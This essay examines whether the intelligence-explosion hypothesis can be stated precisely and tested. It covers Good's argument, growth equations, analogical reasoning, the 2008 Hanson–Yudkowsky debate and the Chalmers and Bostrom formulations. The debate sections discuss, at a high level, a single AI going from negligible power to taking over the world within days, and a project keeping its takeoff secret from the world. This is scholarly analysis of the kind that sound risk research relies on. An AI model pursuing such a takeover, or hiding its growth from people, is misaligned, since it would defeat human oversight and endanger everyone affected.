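# Can the theory of an intelligence explosion be stated precisely and tested?

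## What is an intelligence explosion, and what separates a theory of it from an analogy?

An intelligence explosion is hypothetical growth in AI capability that speeds up because each AI system helps to build a better one. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and dates the mechanism to a 1959 lecture by the British statistician I. J. Good, who named it in 1965.

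The idea has since moved closer to practice. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) notes that AI systems have found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped to write the code of new AI systems and run experiments on how to improve them. The leading companies increasingly talk about having one system design the next. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or their successors and each improvement aids the next. This process need not produce an explosion, and much of the dispute is about what else an explosion would require.

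### Good's argument

The classic statement takes up a few lines of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper mostly about how a brain-like machine might store and recall meanings. Step by step, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
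3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The definition carries the argument as far as the third step. A machine that beats every human engineer at design can presumably design something that no human engineer could. (There is a small gap even here. Good compares the machine with one man, "however clever", and it takes a large organisation to build a computer.)

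The fourth step does not follow from the other three, and Good gives no reason for it, citing only three of his own earlier pieces: a 1951 book review, a 1959 lecture and a 1962 essay. The essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), also uses the word "unquestionably" at this step, with a footnote that cites the review and the lecture. The lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), contains one part of a mechanism. It distinguishes ordinary learning, in which a system improves its procedure for reaching some aim, from "learning of type II", in which the system improves the procedure by which it improves. That definition does not specify how much each round gains or how long it takes.

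Whether an explosion follows depends on both the size of each improvement and the time it takes. Suppose that the first machine designs a successor ten points better on some scale, the next gain is five points, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches twenty points. Or suppose that every successor is 10% better but takes twice as long to design as the one before. Progress then continues forever but keeps slowing down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Good by name, arguing that no explosion need follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop has to wait for something that AI cannot supply.

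Good did guess at the right quantity, the cost of extra intelligence. In his 1965 paper, he called it "fairly probable" that engineers who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. In a footnote to his 1962 essay, he raised the opposite possibility, that a brain above a certain size would meet "insuperable problems of organisation", but he played it down.

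### The missing premise as an equation

Give the machine's capability a number, A. A simple way to write down the feedback loop is then

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the time scale, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly the speed depends on the current level of A. (Ord writes the exponent as r, a letter that other authors use for a different quantity.) Suppose also that the human researchers and the computing power stay the same, so that any change in speed comes from the AI.

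Each small step dA takes a time dA/(kA^p). Add these up from A to 2A and the total is proportional to A^(1−p). Start from twice the level, and it changes by a factor of 2^(1−p). So every doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the doubling before it. If the first takes one year, the rest follows:

| p | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (1,024-fold) | Time to infinity |
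|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 22.6 years | 75 years | never |
| 1 | equally long | 1 year | 10 years | never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | 6.4 months | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 16 days | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | half as long | 17 hours | 2.0 years | 2 years |

Growth is slower than exponential when p is below 1 and exponential when p equals 1. When p is above 1, each doubling is enough shorter than the last that infinitely many fit into a finite time. For example, if p = 1.5 and the first doubling takes 1 year, the next three take about 0.71, 0.5 and 0.35 years, and the infinite series adds up to about 3.4 years.

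The row for p = 0.5 is the awkward one for Good. The loop is real there: every doubling of A makes progress 41% faster in absolute terms, and A has no ceiling. But A also has twice as far to go for its next doubling, so the doublings stretch out, and the tenth takes more than twenty years. Machines go on designing better machines in every row of the table. An explosion needs p above 1, and that is the premise that "unquestionably" covers over. (A model of research that economists built for other purposes gives reasons why p might fall on either side.)

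The last column need not be taken literally. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real capability to reach infinity; something will interfere first. The equation succeeds if it fits a substantial stretch of the path better than equally simple alternatives do. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the infinite case, which is narrower than common usage. They call the broader case "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that the growth rate keeps rising while human labour and computing power stay fixed. Their test for it does not assume a constant p. It measures the percentage by which the pace of progress rises when A rises by 1%. If that figure is above 1%, growth accelerates, but the figure may change as research goes on, and the acceleration stops if it falls to 1% or less.

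### Three claims in one word

The word "explosion" combines three claims that need separate evidence: that progress accelerates, that it goes very far, and that it is sudden and stays within one project. Good's 1962 footnote defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which concerns only speed. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) cites a conversation in which the mathematician John von Neumann discussed ever-accelerating progress. Vinge remarks that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

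A takeoff can accelerate without being sudden, because p and k are separate numbers. With p at 1.5, the whole course lasts 34 years if the first doubling takes ten years, and about fifteen weeks if the first doubling takes a month. Progress can also be fast without accelerating. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade's worth of human-only progress, but the shape of the curve would not change.

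The growth term kA^p has no ceiling, so it doesn't determine how far growth goes. Ord adds a damping term, so that A follows the original curve until it nears some limit and then flattens out. The limit might be the best reasoning possible, or it might be far lower, set by what silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data permit. Growth with an exponent of 1.5 could still stall at eight times the starting level. Good recognized in 1962 that this was an open question. Machines might turn out "fantastically useful" but uninspired, though Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists.

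If two projects follow the same equation six months apart and neither copies the other, whether the leader pulls further ahead depends on p. At p = 1 the follower always has 71% of the leader's capability. At p = 1.5 it has 73% when it starts, but only 25% by the time the leader is six months from the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Acceleration therefore widens a lead, which is why Ord expects recursive self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But this result depends on the assumption of no copying, and an equation with a single A leaves out leaks, published research and rivals who hire each other's staff. Good's 1962 essay recommends a single machine as a policy, saying that there should eventually be only one, under the control of the United Nations, for fear that several would come into conflict.

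### When an analogy is evidence

For most of the idea's history, nobody had measurements to estimate p, and people argued instead from comparisons with events such as the evolution of the human brain or the industrial revolution. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated such comparisons in 2008, in an exchange later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

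According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument by analogy starts from known resemblances between one thing (the source) and another (the target), and concludes that some further feature of the source, or something like it, also belongs to the target. Having this form gives little support to the conclusion. For example, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules among swans as "is congruent with" does among line segments, but nobody concludes that congruent line segments gather in groups because swans of one colour do. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they circle the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These resemblances were real, but Reid had no way of knowing whether they were the ones that make the Earth habitable.

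In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse turned that complaint into conditions for arguing by analogy. The shared features must be causally related to the further feature in the source, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to that relation. Physicists once treated heat conduction by analogy with fluid flow. On Hesse's view, this was no longer justified once they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow.

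Hesse's causal condition may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and conjectured that metal points would attract lightning too. He had no causal account linking the twelve properties to this one, but the argument was still good, and he went straight on to ask for the experiment. *By Parallel Reasoning* (Bartha 2009) sets a looser condition. It requires a clear relationship in the source between the shared features and the further one, and reason to think that the relationship could also hold in the target. Further resemblances can't replace that relationship. For example, microbes live in the frozen lakes of Antarctica, and Mars today resembles those lakes more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the extra resemblance is the cold, which makes life less likely.

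The word "explosion" suggests a comparison between AI research and a nuclear chain reaction, because in both the output of one round sets off the next. A nuclear power station has the same loop, so the loop alone does not explain why a bomb explodes. A bomb explodes because each fission sets off, on average, well over one further fission within a tiny fraction of a second. The comparison therefore supports an intelligence explosion only to the extent that AI research has a counterpart to that number and it can be shown to be high enough. Even a perfect match would give less than the theory needs, because a chain reaction with a constant multiplication factor grows only exponentially (p = 1). Similarly, comparisons with evolution and economic history support the theory only to the extent that the features they share with AI research are the ones that produced the rapid growth.

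Even an analogy that passes often shows only that a hypothesis deserves investigation, not how probable it is. In a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran notes that arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people typically use them on subjects they do not yet understand well enough for anything better.

### What a theory has to supply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a distinction between analogies, which are judged by how similar their source and target are, and models, which are judged by how well they account for data about the target. A theory of the intelligence explosion therefore has to name its variables, specify how to measure them, and rule out some possible observations in advance.

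Good's argument does none of this for the explosion. In the 1965 paper, Good wanted "more quantitative theory and experiment" to prove or disprove its theory of the brain, but proposed nothing similar for the fourth step. Good did predict when an ultraintelligent machine would be built. He guessed 1978 in the 1962 essay, and in the 1965 paper he thought it more probable than not that it would happen within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without refuting the argument, because they had no bearing on what would happen after the machine arrived.

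The growth equation is easier to test once A has a measure. Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level. By their figures, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings of efficiency, or one every nine months. We can't determine p from this trend, because the laboratories also changed their other inputs over those years. If those inputs were fixed, however, doubling times could not lengthen under a constant p above 1 or shorten under a constant p below 1.

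The same authors also calculate how much AI must currently speed up AI research for growth to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and find that each additional point must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents came into use is 9% and rising. That estimate could easily be wrong, but 9% counts against an explosion for now, whereas 20% would have counted for one. No observation bears in this way on Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion.

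Algorithmic efficiency can be measured, and when it rises, the same chips can do more machine labour. But Ord objects that a model built on it describes an efficiency explosion, or a "labour explosion", in which the machines need never become cleverer. Ord treats such models as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on intelligence directly, and thinks a model of growing intelligence itself is still missing.

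## What theory did Yudkowsky propose in 2008, and why did Hanson call it untested?

Good gave no reason why better designers should make design explosively faster, and Yudkowsky tried to supply one. He treated natural selection, human thought and a future AI as optimisation processes, and traced the great changes of pace in history to changes in those processes. He concluded that an AI able to rewrite itself would either stall or improve explosively, with very little room for anything in between.

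Hanson and Yudkowsky began their exchange on their shared blog on 23 June 2008, when Yudkowsky posted an outline of the theory and Hanson replied. Yudkowsky called the outline a "down payment" because he had not yet written the posts explaining its terms. In September he returned to the central term in *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008), and the main debate followed in November and December. By then Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-written AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

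### Optimisation power in bits

An optimisation process, in this theory, is anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Jumble the parts of a car at random and you will almost certainly get something that can't travel at all. Relative to random assembly a working car is fantastically improbable, yet engineers produce them every day, and natural selection produces equally improbable animals. (Neither people nor natural selection have consistent goals, so Yudkowsky offered this description as an approximation.)

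Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) puts a number on the idea. Rank all the possible outcomes by preference, count those that rank at least as high as the outcome that came about, and divide by the total. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, converts the fraction into bits:

optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

An outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. The second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits. Each further bit halves the fraction of outcomes that qualify, so a random search would need about a trillion tries to find one that scores 40 bits. When some outcomes are likelier than others to begin with, the review replaces the fraction with the probability of doing at least as well if no optimiser had acted.

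The score depends heavily on the ranking and on that default. Suppose someone lays ten coins in a row, all heads up, which is one of 1,024 possible rows. If the aim was to have as many heads as possible, no other row does as well, and the score is 10 bits. If the aim was only for the first coin to show heads, half of all rows do as well, and the score is 1 bit. The default matters too if the aim is as many heads as possible but the coins are bent and land heads nine times in ten. An ordinary throw then gives ten heads 35% of the time, and the score is only 1.5 bits.

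Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* soon found cases where the measure gives odd results. One was the task of writing ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours match. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can do it. Writing a pleasant song is much harder but scores less, because far more strings would qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who has already spotted the short program, and that it would be the harder of the two for a blind search. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin landing heads. It can score only about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then uses the resources of a solar system to check that it succeeded. In another case, a fool who happens to know the password to an enormous bank account has more optimisation power than Einstein.

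This limits what one can infer about a system's capability from its score in bits, though it does not refute the definition. Yudkowsky did not equate raw bits with intelligence, which he defined as *efficient* optimisation across many domains. The score alone is also poor evidence that an optimiser was at work. If any optimiser one might meet would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone produces such a result only once in 1,024 tries.

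Attempts to repair the measure have mostly created new problems. A ranking records only order, so it gives second place the same credit whether second is nearly as good as first or barely better than last. A utility function addresses this by assigning each outcome a number for how good it is. But utilities have no fixed zero or unit, and a measure of optimisation should not change when they are rescaled. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reports that Alex Altair ran into this problem with a definition based on how fast utility changes. The review tries measuring every utility from the worst possible outcome. That removes the dependence on scale, but anyone can then change the score by adding an even worse outcome to the list, even if it has no chance of happening.

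Alex Flint and John Wentworth have both approached optimisation as a kind of compression. Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) starts from the idea that optimisation pushes the world from any of a large number of states into a small set, so that it takes fewer bits to describe where the world ends up. According to the review, Wentworth's extra bits are just extra units of utility, so doubling the utility scale also doubles the optimisation power. A commenter on the review thinks that choosing the default is the whole problem. A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, but saying how much easier requires already knowing what makes some tasks harder than others, which is roughly what the measure was meant to explain.

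In *How to measure optimisation power*, a discussion of whether any agreed measure existed, one participant called Yudkowsky's of little practical use and preferred a test by the AI researcher Shane Legg. Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier defined *universal intelligence*, which grades an agent instead of a single outcome:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 as much. This solves the problem of the fool and the bank account, because the password is useless in nearly every other environment. But nobody can compute K in general, and its value depends on which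 computer runs the programs, so the choice of computer becomes a new arbitrary baseline. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts that choice.

A theory can use either definition without anyone calculating the defined quantity exactly. Still, Yudkowsky made only qualitative claims and did not try to estimate how many bits sex or science had added to the processes they changed.

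### Protected optimisers

To explain the pace of history, Yudkowsky split the speed of an optimisation process into three factors: how good the options are in the search's current neighbourhood, how many resources it has to try them, and how efficiently it uses those resources. For natural selection, the neighbourhood is the set of nearby mutations and the resources are the individuals in the population. He offered one rough formula, which he admitted was "eyeballing". If the benefits of good mutations follow an exponential distribution, speed should rise with the logarithm of population until the population is large enough to try everything nearby. Under this formula, increasing a population from a thousand animals to a million only doubles the speed. Yudkowsky noted that a laboratory could check this.

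Yudkowsky distinguished object-level innovations, which are products of a process such as natural selection, from meta-level innovations, which change how the process works. A better amoeba is an object-level innovation because the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection does not change. Sex was a meta-level innovation because it changed the cycle by allowing genes from different parents to recombine. Writing and science similarly changed how people think, but they did not change the brain itself. We have the same cortex and cerebellum as the first farmers.

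In Yudkowsky's terms, the optimiser had been *protected*, because its products hardly ever changed it. Progress could still accelerate, because one discovery leads to others, but the optimiser itself ran at a roughly constant rate. Occasionally something like sex or science did change the optimiser, which he called the meta level, and a faster epoch began.

A self-improving AI would have no such protection. Suppose that a programmer asks an AI for a better method of storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI itself uses such a method. If it installs the improvement, it becomes better at the next task, which may be another improvement. Humans built bridges and developed theories of gravity, but doing so did not redesign their brains.

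### Flat or explosive

Yudkowsky described this change as folding the graph of progress in on itself, and illustrated it with a bond. A bond that pays $10 a year gives you $30 after three years if you take the payments out. If you put each payment into more bonds, you get compound interest. The fold replaces y = f(t) with dy/dt = f(y), so progress depends on the level already reached instead of the date. The straight line y = mt turns into dy/dt = my, whose solution is an exponential.

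Yudkowsky then applied the fold to history. Roughly constant selection had improved brains at a steady or slightly rising rate, and roughly constant brains had improved technology exponentially or a little faster. He expected that connecting the end of this chain to its beginning would make progress "either flatline or blow up". He took the threshold between these outcomes from nuclear physics. If each neutron leads to 0.9994 more, about a four-hundredth of the original number remain after ten thousand rounds; at 1.0006, the number grows about four hundredfold. Flatlining was already familiar from real programs. An optimising compiler can rewrite its own code once, gain perhaps 50% in speed, and then find nothing more to improve. EURISKO, an early program that revised its own rules of thumb, managed a few rounds before it stopped improving.

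The mathematics also allows growth that is neither flat nor explosive. Compound interest is the case p = 1 of the growth equation, so it never explodes. Folding a curve that flattens like a square root gives the case p = 0.5, which doesn't explode either. Folding an exponential curve gives dy/dt = e^y, and y then reaches infinity at a finite date. Yudkowsky mentioned this equation but said that he was not literally asserting it. The conclusion therefore depends on the shape of f for an AI, and history gives us at best the shapes for natural selection and for human brains.

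Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could solve such equations to describe a real AI, which would meet sudden insights and bottlenecks along the way. Part of what he meant by a narrow gap concerned human time scales. A processor running at two billion steps per second takes about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. Out of all the speeds at which a machine might improve itself, he saw no reason why it should land in the range where people could comfortably watch. (This is persuasive only if the machine's pace has little to do with ours. While people still choose the experiments and buy the chips, it has a great deal to do with ours.)

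One possible objection is that each gain in intelligence might require exponentially more effort than the one before. Yudkowsky answered that human evolution shows no sign of this. He argued that selection pressure on our ancestors had been roughly constant, yet later gains had not taken exponentially longer. They had not needed vastly more hardware either, since a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's. In *New report*, which announced his longer treatment of 2013, Yudkowsky instead wrote that selection pressure had probably increased over that period. If so, the increase could have hidden diminishing returns.

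In the June outline, Yudkowsky acknowledged, "All of this is still mere analogic reasoning." He thought the analogies were good for qualitative predictions at best. He added that he was choosing them based on beliefs he had not yet posted, so his readers could not judge whether he had good reasons for his choices.

### The test against history

In November Hanson tried to state the argument in a few lines, since Yudkowsky had not yet done so. In Hanson's version, a machine can rewrite all of its code, while people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. A mind that works on improving itself grows faster as it gets smarter, and faster still if it can change more of its parts. Whatever grows faster eventually wins, so if the advantage is large enough, a single computer could go from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world within days. Yudkowsky answered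 that his thesis had a different "format". He would fit curves to the history of optimisation, then feed the output back into the optimiser, and the resulting curve would be flat below some threshold and explosive above it.

Hanson had already looked for a way to check this in June. He read Yudkowsky's outline as a ranking of innovations by how much they should speed up growth:

1. New kinds of optimiser come first: natural selection, then human brains with culture, then a fully self-improving AI.
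2. Improvements to the workings of an existing optimiser come next, such as cells, sex, writing and science.
3. Object-level innovations come last.

If this is right, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with the first group and the next largest with the second. Hanson began with five dramatic events in the fossil record. The last column gives Yudkowsky's November comments on each item in the list.

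| Event | Billion years ago | Yudkowsky's reading |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | Opened up rich new possibilities; "a matter of taste" whether the change was meta-level |
| Filamentous prokaryotes (simple cells in chains) | 3.5 | Unimportant |
| Single-celled eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 1.8 | Unimportant |
| Sexual eukaryotes | 1.1 | The model case of a meta-level change |
| Multicellular animals | 0.6 | Opened a huge range of new designs, but left evolution working as before |

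By Hanson's count, perhaps two of the five belonged to the second group and none to the first, and the arrival of human culture was far less noticeable than any of the five. Because the fossil record is poor, he concluded only that the data do not strongly support the ranking. The test is also weak because the oldest traces of cells are the oldest traces of life, so fossils could hardly show the start of natural selection as a separate event.

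The human record is better. Hanson identified three transitions: the arrival of humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago, and industry about 200 years ago. Only the first introduced a new kind of optimiser, so the theory seems to require that it was by far the strongest, but by Hanson's growth figures the three were similar in size. Hanson also doubted that writing explained the rise of farming, or that scientific thinking explained the rise of industry. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote did little for crops. He thought it more likely that people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had come and gone in many societies without much effect, and he guessed that industrial growth took off when economies became dense enough to support networks of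 specialists.

Hanson accepted that meta-level innovations are probably stronger on average, but he thought this correlation looked much weaker than Yudkowsky needed. An AI might well be able to change its own workings but lack the wisdom to change them usefully.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky was surprised by Hanson's exercise. He wrote that he had not thought to derive such predictions, partly because he was not an economist and partly because the matter looked too complicated. He praised Hanson for trying, but said his own view could support conclusions like "things should speed up here", not a prediction that a doubling time should halve.

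Yudkowsky also objected to measuring growth by counting people and resources, as Hanson did, because a better design need not produce more of either. Suppose a new wolf is 20% better at hunting but needs 10% more energy each day. If the supply of rabbits is fixed, it may replace the old wolf and leave fewer wolves overall. Better weapons can likewise spread through human societies without increasing the population. To see how sex changed natural selection, Yudkowsky would have measured how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, or how much complexity a genome can maintain. Both are hard to determine from fossils. He could not say whether sex should have led to more new species or fewer.

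This is a fair point about wolves, but it also weakens Yudkowsky's case. If neither population nor fossils can reveal the speed of optimisation, the past can't support the theory any more than it can refute it, yet Yudkowsky was still relying on the past for the curves he wanted to fold. In *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, a later discussion of Hanson's post, a reader suggested that deeper changes should take longer to show up, because they alter the acceleration of progress before its speed. That may be true, but unless someone specifies the delay, almost any jump in growth could be the late effect of some earlier innovation.

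Yudkowsky conceded that he had not thought to count farming as a major innovation, and when he added it, he too placed it before writing. Sowing seeds was an object-level trick, but it led to a hundred times as many people, then to surpluses, cities and specialists, and in the cities to writing. He also denied that he thought an innovation matters in proportion to how "meta" it is. He said that some object-level innovations are huge and that progress can accelerate without any meta-level change. He argued that meta-level changes are rare in evolution because each must benefit its carriers within a generation or two, however much it might speed up evolution later.

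Yudkowsky now argued that history shows what happens without recursion, and that readers should imagine the effect of adding it. Hanson agreed that an innovation's force depends on much more than its level. But in June he had already questioned Yudkowsky's claim that after a meta-level change "everything proceeds faster from there". He asked why anyone should expect the next such change to bring a speedup if past speedups had no particular connection with such changes.

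Yudkowsky's remaining defence was that a coarse prediction needs less data than a precise one. Forecasting an economy's doubling time requires a close fit to past growth, but predicting that nobody will find fossil rabbits in Precambrian rock requires much less. He put the question of a smooth takeoff in the second class. This comparison makes his theory look better supported than it was. A single Precambrian rabbit would contradict much of established biology, while a smooth takeoff requires only that the curves for AI have a certain shape, and nobody had seen those curves.

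Unlike Good's argument, the theory ruled out some outcomes. In December, Yudkowsky listed outcomes that "shouldn't happen". One was an AI that improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. Another was an AI that its programmers push to human level and somewhat beyond, and that keeps improving smoothly without ever understanding its own workings or setting off an intelligence explosion.

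### Who checks the concepts?

Hanson called the theory untested for a reason beyond its poor performance against fossils. He argued that new concepts are far too easy to invent, so people should test them where facts are plentiful before applying them to anything remote. For example, someone who explains the great voids in space by a new kind of matter should first look for that matter nearby. Economists had spent decades testing their ideas about growth against data and against each other, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his ideas about optimisation largely on his own and was applying them first to an event that no one had seen.

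The two had already argued in November about what makes a concept suitable. Hanson held that no concept is deep or shallow in itself, only suited or unsuited to a purpose. A hammer's weight matters if you have to carry it, for example, and its colour matters if you want to hang it on a wall. That is true, but we still need to know which concepts suit an AI that redesigns itself. Yudkowsky replied the next day by asking where Hanson's concepts came from. He thought that grouping human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the one heading of "singularity" very nearly settled the argument. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because we know what its poison does to the junction between nerve and muscle. The second kind of prediction can cover unprecedented cases, provided that their parts are familiar.

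Yudkowsky also argued that a theory can pass a test without the test supporting all of its details. Some economists model new ideas as combinations of old ones. If people combine ideas three at a time, 100 ideas offer 161,700 combinations and 200 offer about 1.3 million, so the supply soon exceeds what anyone could explore. Yudkowsky pointed out that when such a model fits the data, the fit supports only the claim that there are more ideas than people to exploit them. The model doesn't need the assumption about threes to fit the data, and that assumption would be useless as a guide to building an AI.

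Yudkowsky then turned to Hanson's own 1998 model of growth with machine intelligence, in which machine workers became cheaper over time but no minds thought faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions one could add to a standard model before it stopped counting as tested. Hanson replied that his model was a simple version of a standard approach and represented all labour as one quantity, but he gave no general criterion. He also conceded that an observer before humans existed might not have had enough evidence nearby to find the concepts that would predict humans.

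I think Yudkowsky and Hanson were each right about the other's weak point, and an error in Hanson's method would not have made Yudkowsky's method any better tested.

 Testing on known cases shows whether a concept works for those cases, and all the economies that economists had studied relied on human researchers.

Hanson's sharpest criticism concerned the choice between flat and explosive growth. He imagined a company that surveys many models of demand for its product and finds that in nearly all of them, either sales barely grow and the investors lose their million dollars, or the investors soon make billions. The company concludes that it is an excellent investment even at odds of a thousand to one. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments ever return billions, however large a share of abstract models predict such returns. Feedback loops are also common. Larger populations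 contain more inventors, and cheaper transport allows the specialisation that improves transport. Growth usually stays exponential despite these loops, because the easy gains are made first.

Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google exist, so no universal law forbids explosive success. He also used "recursive" only for a loop in which the final output changes the design of an optimiser near the start of the chain. Hanson thought his transport example already had a new loop of this sort.

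### Where the debate stood in December 2008

On 10 December, in a post titled "What Core Argument?", Hanson reviewed what he had heard and found "just not much there". He understood the claim to be that one AI could go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week. He guessed that this meant its capability would grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings, which works out to one every two to three hours. He thought few AI researchers or growth economists would have predicted anything like this. Yudkowsky compared the event with the origins of life and of human minds, but Hanson saw no reason to think these were the right comparisons. He objected that the growth mathematics included two factors that speed each other up but left out dozens of others, including diminishing returns. He also had "yet to comprehend" the argument from the brains of chimpanzees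 and humans.

In the comments, Yudkowsky rejected the figure of twenty orders of magnitude in a week, except perhaps for the very end of the process. He expected people to spend some years bringing an AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology. The next day he added that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson observed that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret that long.

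Yudkowsky and Hanson also failed to agree on diminishing returns. Yudkowsky accepted that returns must diminish at some point, but argued that human intelligence has many visible flaws, so a machine could surpass it just by correcting them. He estimated that scientists spend so little of their time on the key insights that the thinking part of research could go at least a thousand times faster. Hanson replied that a person can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car, and again asked for a direct and clear argument.

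## Can the theory be reduced to a few precise claims?

Since the 2008 debate, philosophers have restated the theory as a list of premises, which shows which assumption it depends on. Economists have restated it as an equation in which that assumption is a number.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

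1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every step assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others. A war, a ban or a lack of interest could stop them.

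The third premise corresponds to the step that Good called unquestionable, and Chalmers gives a proof for it. The proof defines δ as the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its designer. It assumes that any system at least δ more intelligent than its designer can design a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself. Each successor can then design another, with a gain of at least δ each time, so intelligence eventually passes any level, including AI++. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains can approach a limit. Chalmers, in a 2012 reply also titled *The Singularity*, pointed out that the definitions already rule out gains smaller than δ. A critic therefore has to dispute the assumption that such a successor is always possible.

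That supposition rests on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers it the argument's most crucial assumption and lists ways it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might diminish, with each gain only half the one before.

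Chalmers's argument still works if the thesis holds only for one class of systems and only for a limited number of steps. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence and each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations are enough to reach it. The result depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, because equal steps on one scale become ever smaller steps on its logarithm. Chalmers therefore requires a scale that roughly matches what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

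Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence, for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. Let G be any capacity that amplifies itself, so that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with still more G. Let H be a capacity that we care about and that rises with G. Programming ability might serve as G and some kind of reasoning as H. If G explodes, H explodes too, but only as long as it keeps rising with G. Such a link is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

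None of this determines how quickly the improvements happen. If every generation is 10% better than the last and takes equally long to build, growth is only exponential (the case p = 1). Chalmers gets "soon after" from a separate premise, that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

### Bostrom's ratio and Thorstad's objection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the matter as a ratio in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

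rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power here means the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality, rather than Yudkowsky's count of bits. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. By definition, then, the rate at which intelligence grows equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, just as a car's speed equals the fuel it burns per hour divided by the fuel it needs per kilometre.

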